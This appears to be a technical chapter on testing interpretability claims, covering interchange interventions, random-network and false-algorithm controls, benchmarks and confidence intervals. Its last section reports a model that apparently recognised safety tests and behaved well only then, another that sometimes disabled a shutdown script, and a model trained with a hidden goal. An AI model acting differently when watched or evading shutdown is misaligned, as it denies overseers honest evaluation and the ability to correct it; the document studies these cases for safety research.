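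Two descriptions that seem to contradict each other can both be faithful. Suppose a hidden state holds a, b and c in separate coordinates, and later layers add them up. One researcher claims the network uses a + b as an intermediate variable, and another claims it uses b + c. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (7, 0, 2) as the source, replacing a and b together gives 7 + 0 + 3 = 10, as the first claim predicts. Replacing b and c together gives 1 + 0 + 2 = 3, as the second predicts. Both claims pass on every pair of inputs because each one merges two of the three numbers into a single variable. Passing therefore doesn't show that the network has already added either pair.

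Swapping a by itself shows this, because that swap also works in this hidden state. In a layer that keeps only a + b and c, both that swap and the claim about b + c would fail. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) would produce the same hidden state in that layer, but b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second, so no mapping, however complex, could recover b + c from the hidden state.

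## Tests, controls and benchmarks for proposed abstractions

An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 95% supports a claim about a network only if false claims would score much lower. Researchers can test this by running the same search on a network that does not contain the algorithm, or by searching for an algorithm they know to be wrong. They can also delete the part of the hidden state that the search found, and repeat the search from a different random start.

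| Check | Shortcut it can catch | Shortcut that can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Same search on a network with random weights | A map that computes the answer itself | A map that joins two features the trained network really has |
| Same search for a deliberately false algorithm | A map flexible enough to fit unrelated rules | A false algorithm that beats the ones chosen as controls |
| Deleting the part that the search found | A direction that matters only when someone swaps it | A part whose removal disrupts the network for some other reason |
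| Repeating the search with new random seeds | A result that depends on a lucky start | A shortcut that every run finds |

### Random networks and the dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and causal abstraction have all produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, including the untrained Pythia models that Sutter and colleagues matched to an algorithm.

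The paper's most direct remedy is a hypothesis test. The researcher applies the whole method to the trained network and records its score. The researcher then applies it to B copies of the network with random weights and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1).

If all 20 random copies score lower than the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one of them matches it, p is 2/21, or about 0.095. For distributed alignment search (DAS), each copy needs its own newly trained alignment map, because a map fitted to the trained network would fail on a random copy and make the test too easy to pass.

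The paper tried this on probes, with 100 random copies per experiment. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but they did not significantly beat the random copies in any layer. Probes for parts of speech significantly beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Layers that fail this test may still contain the information, because much of it is present in the vectors that represent individual words and survives a pass through random layers, so the comparison measures what the trained layers add.

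What to randomise depends on the question. A researcher can keep the word vectors and randomise the layers above them, randomise a single block, or use a checkpoint from early in training. The paper's experiment with Pythia-160m kept the word vectors and measured how well probes could predict the coordinates of places from their names. The word vectors alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 0.38. The trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, which is evidence that training had added some spatial information.

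A random-weight control is well suited to catching powerful non-linear maps, which can supply the answers themselves. It is much less useful against a parasite feature such as the one that made gender control the verb. Random networks probably lack a reliable direction for changing the verb's number, so the false rule would score higher on the trained model, which would count as evidence for the rule.

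More broadly, the paper proposes treating explanations as statistical estimates. The researcher first states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are admissible, and how to measure errors. The researcher then reports the uncertainty and tests the result against alternatives such as random networks. IIA fits this scheme, with interchange interventions as the questions and an error of 0 or 1 for each.

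More data will reduce the uncertainty, but the paper considers it a deeper problem that several incompatible explanations can answer all the questions equally well. In that case, it recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. The framework requires researchers to state which questions they chose, but it does not stop them from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

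### Deliberately false algorithms

Searching for a variable from a false algorithm can expose a parasite feature, because the search uses the same trained network as the search for the proposed variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, searches for carries worth 1 to 9 exposed the supposed carry variable as a parasite feature.

The same kind of control changes the ranking of methods on CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks from 2024. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares the published scores for DAS with those for copying the whole hidden state. DAS copies only part of the state, yet its median score was two to three times as high at every model size. If copying part of the state has more effect than copying all of it, the rest of the source's hidden state must counteract that effect, and DAS has learned to leave it out.

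CausalGym also includes a control task in which the method has to produce arbitrary labels. Selectivity is the main score minus the control score. By this measure, DAS typically did better than copying the whole state at only the two smallest of nine model sizes. Much of its apparent advantage came from being trained on the outputs, which helps with arbitrary labels too.

A false algorithm is a useful control only if its predictions differ from the proposed algorithm's on the pairs tested. If the carry is the same in the base and the source, an algorithm with a carry worth 7 and one with a carry worth 10 both predict no change, so such pairs cannot distinguish them. *PLOT* (2026) therefore uses two test sets for each variable, one where the source changes the variable's value and one where it does not. A method that finds nothing can score perfectly on the second set.

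The second set is still necessary. Suppose we claim that a location in an adding network holds S1 = a + b, but it holds the full total, a + b + c. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 3) as the source, the swap gives 12, as the claim predicts, because c is 3 in both inputs. With (2, 1, 5) as the source, S1 does not change, so the claim predicts that the answer will stay at 6, but the network returns 8.

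Low scores for false algorithms show that the search cannot fit just any algorithm, but they do not establish the proposed one, because an untested algorithm might score as well. The control also has to be about as easy to fit as the real hypothesis. If a researcher compares a one-bit variable with a false algorithm that requires the map to memorise a thousand random labels, the false algorithm will score lower whether or not the hypothesis is true.

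### Deletion beside patching

Deleting a part of the network tests whether that part is necessary, so it can cast doubt on a part that passed an interchange intervention, as it did for the supposed carry variable.

The two tests can also disagree for a harmless reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1, two units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting just one unit to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. By the deletion test, neither unit is necessary, although together they fully determine the output.

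Interchange interventions do better here. If A alone determined the output, copying A's value from a run on input 0 into a run on input 1 should change the output to 0. The output stays at 1, so the claim that A alone determines it has an IIA of 75% over the four possible input pairs. Copying A and B together gives the predicted output for every pair. We know which units to swap together in this network, but in a large one, pathways may back each other up only in some contexts, and finding the right combination is an open problem.

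A feature can contribute to a model's answer without being necessary for it. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small and found features that responded strongly to particular names. Deleting one reduced the model's preference for the corresponding name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. But after Munigety deleted fifteen of them at once, the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts. More selective features also tended to have weaker effects (a correlation of −0.56), so selectivity was a poor guide to importance.

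Deletion can also make a component look more important than it is. Removing the component may push later layers into a state they never normally reach, and the resulting errors show only that the network was disrupted. Deleting random subspaces of the same size, as Sutter and colleagues did, gives a baseline for the errors caused by disruption alone.

### Repeated runs

Training an alignment map involves random choices, such as its starting point and the order of the examples. Repeating the training shows how much the score depends on them. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) repeated one of its experiments three times and found a spread of about ±0.9 percentage points. Its other results come from single runs, as is usual on the benchmark it uses.

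A spread this small makes chance an unlikely explanation for a 20-point difference, but it is not evidence against a systematic shortcut. The direction that fits a false rule may be as easy to find as the one that fits the true rule, in which case every run will find it. Retraining the network itself with a new seed instead tests whether the algorithm is typical of networks trained this way, which it doesn't have to be for a claim about one particular network to be true.

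### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers used to test their methods on different tasks and models, which made the results hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, standardised the tests. One of its two tracks covers circuits, the connections responsible for a behaviour. The other, the causal-variable track, covers the kind of claim made in causal abstraction.

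In the causal-variable track, the benchmark supplies an algorithm and names one of its variables. An entrant submits a map, its inverse, the coordinates that are supposed to hold the variable, and the token positions where they apply. The score is IIA on prepared pairs of inputs. The tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and RAVEL, which covers facts about cities. The four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B, and each is tested only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate.

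*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark. One team entered the causal-variable track, with two extensions of DAS. The "orthogonal" method passes the features through a simple non-linear function, and the "non-linear" method also uses a small neural network during training. The scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer's score in brackets.

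| Variable | Whole hidden state | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 53 (62) | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country of a city | 47 (53) | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language of a city | 47 (57) | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry in addition | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |
| Position of the right answer | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
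| Letter of the right answer | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |

The new methods did best on facts about cities, beating DAS by 8 to 12 points on average, but made no progress on the carry. On most variables, features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the ordinary coordinates of the hidden state, although many researchers had hoped these features would isolate concepts more cleanly.

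The last row shows why the scores need a baseline. A perfect score for the letter of the right answer is weak evidence that DAS has isolated something, because copying the entire hidden state also scores 100% in the best layer. By that point the hidden state presumably contains little that matters except the answer. For the position of the right answer, DAS scores 23 points more than copying the whole state in the best layer, which is much better evidence.

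Averaging scores over layers can also favor methods in which the map, rather than the model, computes the variable. Such a map can score well at every layer. If the model computes the variable only in its middle layers, a correct method should find nothing in the early ones, which lowers its average. Using the best layer's score avoids this problem, but the more layers are tested, the more likely it is that one scores well by chance.

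Arad and colleagues acknowledge that a non-linear map may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls. Their two new methods gave similar results, which is mildly reassuring because it means the more flexible one gained little from the extra freedom. A random-weight control would be more convincing. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* compares its results with random subspaces of the same size, which is a weaker control because those subspaces aren't trained to fit the answers.

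### Networks that contain a known algorithm

Nobody knows which variables Llama-3.1-8B uses, so a benchmark on it can only measure agreement with a proposed algorithm. If researchers build a network to run a particular algorithm, they can compare a method's findings with the algorithm the network runs.

Tracr, which Google DeepMind researchers released in 2023, compiles short programs into the weights of a transformer. It assigns each program variable its own coordinates, so the correct mapping is known exactly. But the weights are much sparser and tidier than those produced by training. The small transformers in InterpBench, from 2024, are closer to ordinary networks. They were trained to give a chosen algorithm's answers under interchange interventions, and penalised for relying on anything outside the planned circuit.

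This training makes the weights more realistic but the ground truth less certain. Researchers know that a Tracr network runs the algorithm because the compiler built it to do so, but they know only that an InterpBench network passes interchange interventions at the chosen locations. If a network can pass these interventions without running the algorithm, InterpBench may contain such networks.

Newer planted networks are larger and test different skills. Liu and Chen's hidden pathways, in models of up to 7 billion parameters, test whether a method can recognise a success achieved in the wrong way. In another experiment, researchers trained a language model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who did not know the goal tried to find it. Some colleagues succeeded by searching the training data, a small part of which was obviously suspicious, so it is unclear how well their approach would work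 on a model whose goal arose by accident.

The circuit track gives one indication of how well results on planted networks carry over to pretrained models. Arad and colleagues report scores for several methods that rank a network's connections by importance. On InterpBench, a simple method that replaces activations with their averages scored 0.78, and an elaborate method that uses activations from other inputs scored 0.71. On pretrained models, the elaborate method's circuits matched the model's behaviour more closely than the simple method's in 10 of 11 comparisons.

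The two scores are not strictly comparable. On InterpBench the right circuit is known, while on pretrained models the score depends on how well a circuit reproduces the model's preferences. The tests on pretrained models also replaced activations with ones from other inputs, which may have favoured the second method. Still, anyone who chose between the methods using InterpBench alone would have picked the one that usually did worse on pretrained models.

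Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team is sceptical for a related reason. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, it writes that toy models, very small language models and specially constructed models are so artificial that researchers can easily end up studying quirks that will not generalise. The team does not reject such work but holds it to a higher standard. Planted networks are most useful for refuting methods. If a method cannot find a variable that a compiler put in a known place, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, but finding the variable does not establish that the method would work on one.

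### How uncertain an IIA of 0.90 is

Suppose a researcher tests 200 pairs of base and source, and the network agrees with the algorithm on 180 of them. The IIA is 0.90, but a different 200 pairs would have given a slightly different figure. If the pairs are independent and come from the distribution that the claim is about, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval of

0.90 ± √(ln(2/0.05) ÷ (2 × 200)) = 0.90 ± 0.096,

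or roughly 0.80 to 1.00. This formula holds for any score between 0 and 1. Since each swap either succeeds or fails, we can use the exact binomial interval instead, which is narrower, at 0.85 to 0.94. The data are therefore compatible with a true IIA of 0.86 but not with one of 0.80.

These intervals assume that the researcher fixed the hypothesis and the number of pairs in advance. The intervals must be wider if the researcher tested 32 layers on the same pairs and reported only the best one, or checked the score after every swap and stopped when it looked good.

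| How the researcher obtained 180 successes in 200 swaps | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| One hypothesis, fixed number of swaps, exact binomial | 0.85 to 0.94 |
| The same, with Hoeffding's inequality | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| Best of 32 layers, with a correction for the number of layers | 0.77 to 1.00 |
| One hypothesis, free to stop after any swap | 0.71 to 1.00 |

The last two rows use versions of Hoeffding's inequality, so the second row is the fair comparison for them.

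Swaps that share an input are not independent. The method in *Bucketing the Good Apples* tries every swap between sampled inputs and links two inputs only if the swap succeeds in both directions. With 15 inputs, there are 210 swaps between different inputs, and one unusual input affects 28 of them. Treating all 210 as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow.

The interval also applies only to the mixture of pairs tested. Suppose 150 of the 200 source inputs left the variable unchanged, and all 150 of those swaps succeeded. Then all 20 failures occurred among the 50 swaps that should have changed the variable. The IIA on those 50 is 30/50 = 0.60, with an exact interval of 0.45 to 0.74, well below the overall IIA of 0.90.

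### Certified Interventional Fidelity

In 2024, Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit preserves a model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains unnecessary parts. They applied the tests to six published circuits. The circuits written into a network by hand came close to the ideal, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

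*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides guarantees for a wider range of scores, including IIA. The researcher first declares a distribution of inputs and a distribution of interventions. The method gives an interval for the average score that remains valid however often the researcher checks the results. The researcher may test more of the interventions that seem likely to fail, provided that a fixed share of interventions still comes from the declared distribution. Weighting the results corrects for the uneven sampling.

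The version of Hoeffding's inequality that allows for repeated checking needs many trials because it ignores how consistent the results are. Asiaee's more efficient intervals are based on a betting argument. For example, suppose a gambler bets against the hypothesis that the IIA is only 0.90, using the largest stake Asiaee allows and odds that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Each successful swap then multiplies the gambler's money by 1.05, and each failure multiplies it by 0.55. After 62 successes in a row, the money has grown more than twentyfold. If the IIA were 0.90, the chance of the money ever growing that much would be at most 5%, so the gambler can reject the hypothesis. The actual bets start small, and the quickest certification in Asiaee's experiments took 64 trials.

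That case came from a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee simplified its 512-unit second hidden layer in several ways and tested whether each simplified network gave the same answer as the original after matching swaps. The figures below are for versions that keep 256 units. Each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, except in the last column, where it had a 50% chance.

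| Simplification | Agreement, 10% swapped | Trials to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Trials to certify 0.90, betting | Agreement, 50% swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 | 0.689 |
| Merge units with learned functions | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 | 0.559 |
| Keep units at random | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 | 0.521 |

Higher thresholds require more trials. For the first simplification, certifying an agreement of 0.95 took 252 trials with betting and 6,888 with Hoeffding's inequality. In GPT-2 Small, certifying that a 13-head circuit for indirect object identification recovers at least 90% of the model's behaviour took 102 trials. Certifying a three-head circuit at the same threshold took 110 trials, so a certificate at this level hardly distinguishes the two circuits.

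The last column shows how much the results depend on the declared interventions. None of the simplifications comes near 0.90 when half of the units are swapped. A report of only the 10% results would be accurate, but readers might assume that it covers much larger changes.

The row for randomly chosen units shows the other limit of the guarantee. A random half of a layer receives a certificate for 0.90, even though it doesn't explain how the network recognises digits. Asiaee states that the method guarantees the estimate of a score and does not establish that the abstraction captures the right causal structure. A parasite feature with a true IIA of 0.97 would be certified just as quickly as a faithful variable with the same IIA, and more trials would only make the researcher more certain of that score.

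### Judging methods by their usefulness

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, as Neel Nanda explained in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* instead recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety, finding a "proxy task" on today's models that stands in for it, and judging methods by whether they succeed at that task.

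The team bases this argument on its own experience. It spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, measuring progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations. After six months of this, the team had learned little about whether the features were useful. It learned more by testing them on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on the features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false.

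Its main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the hidden state associated with this recognition. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. This simple intervention did at least as well as features from sparse autoencoders.

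This standard admits shortcuts too, and the team discusses one in the same example. The direction might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts that this happened but thinks it is important to check. The problem resembles the one with gender and verbs, where a parasite feature works well if the task is only to change the verb.

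Optimising for a proxy task can also improve performance on the task without advancing the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly writes that it should lie. This detector could do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team therefore recommends regularly looking for ways a method could succeed at the task but fail at the real goal.

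Some proxy tasks test an explanation. The team allows the task to be a prediction that could turn out wrong, and used one to investigate why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. From the model's written reasoning, the researchers concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt gave shutdown priority, and it always did. This counts against the idea that the model was determined to avoid shutdown. But a model that preferred to keep running and also obeyed clear orders would have complied too, so the result does not settle which explanation is right. Predicting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, as Huang and colleagues did, is a useful task of the same kind.

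*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that judging interpretability by the same metrics as methods that ignore a model's internals selects for work that scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a pragmatic view but points out that a benchmark of usefulness can still reward spurious findings if it has no baseline and no estimate of uncertainty. For the steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a suitable baseline would be how often the model misbehaves when researchers subtract other directions of the same size, including some related to misbehaviour but not to recognising tests.
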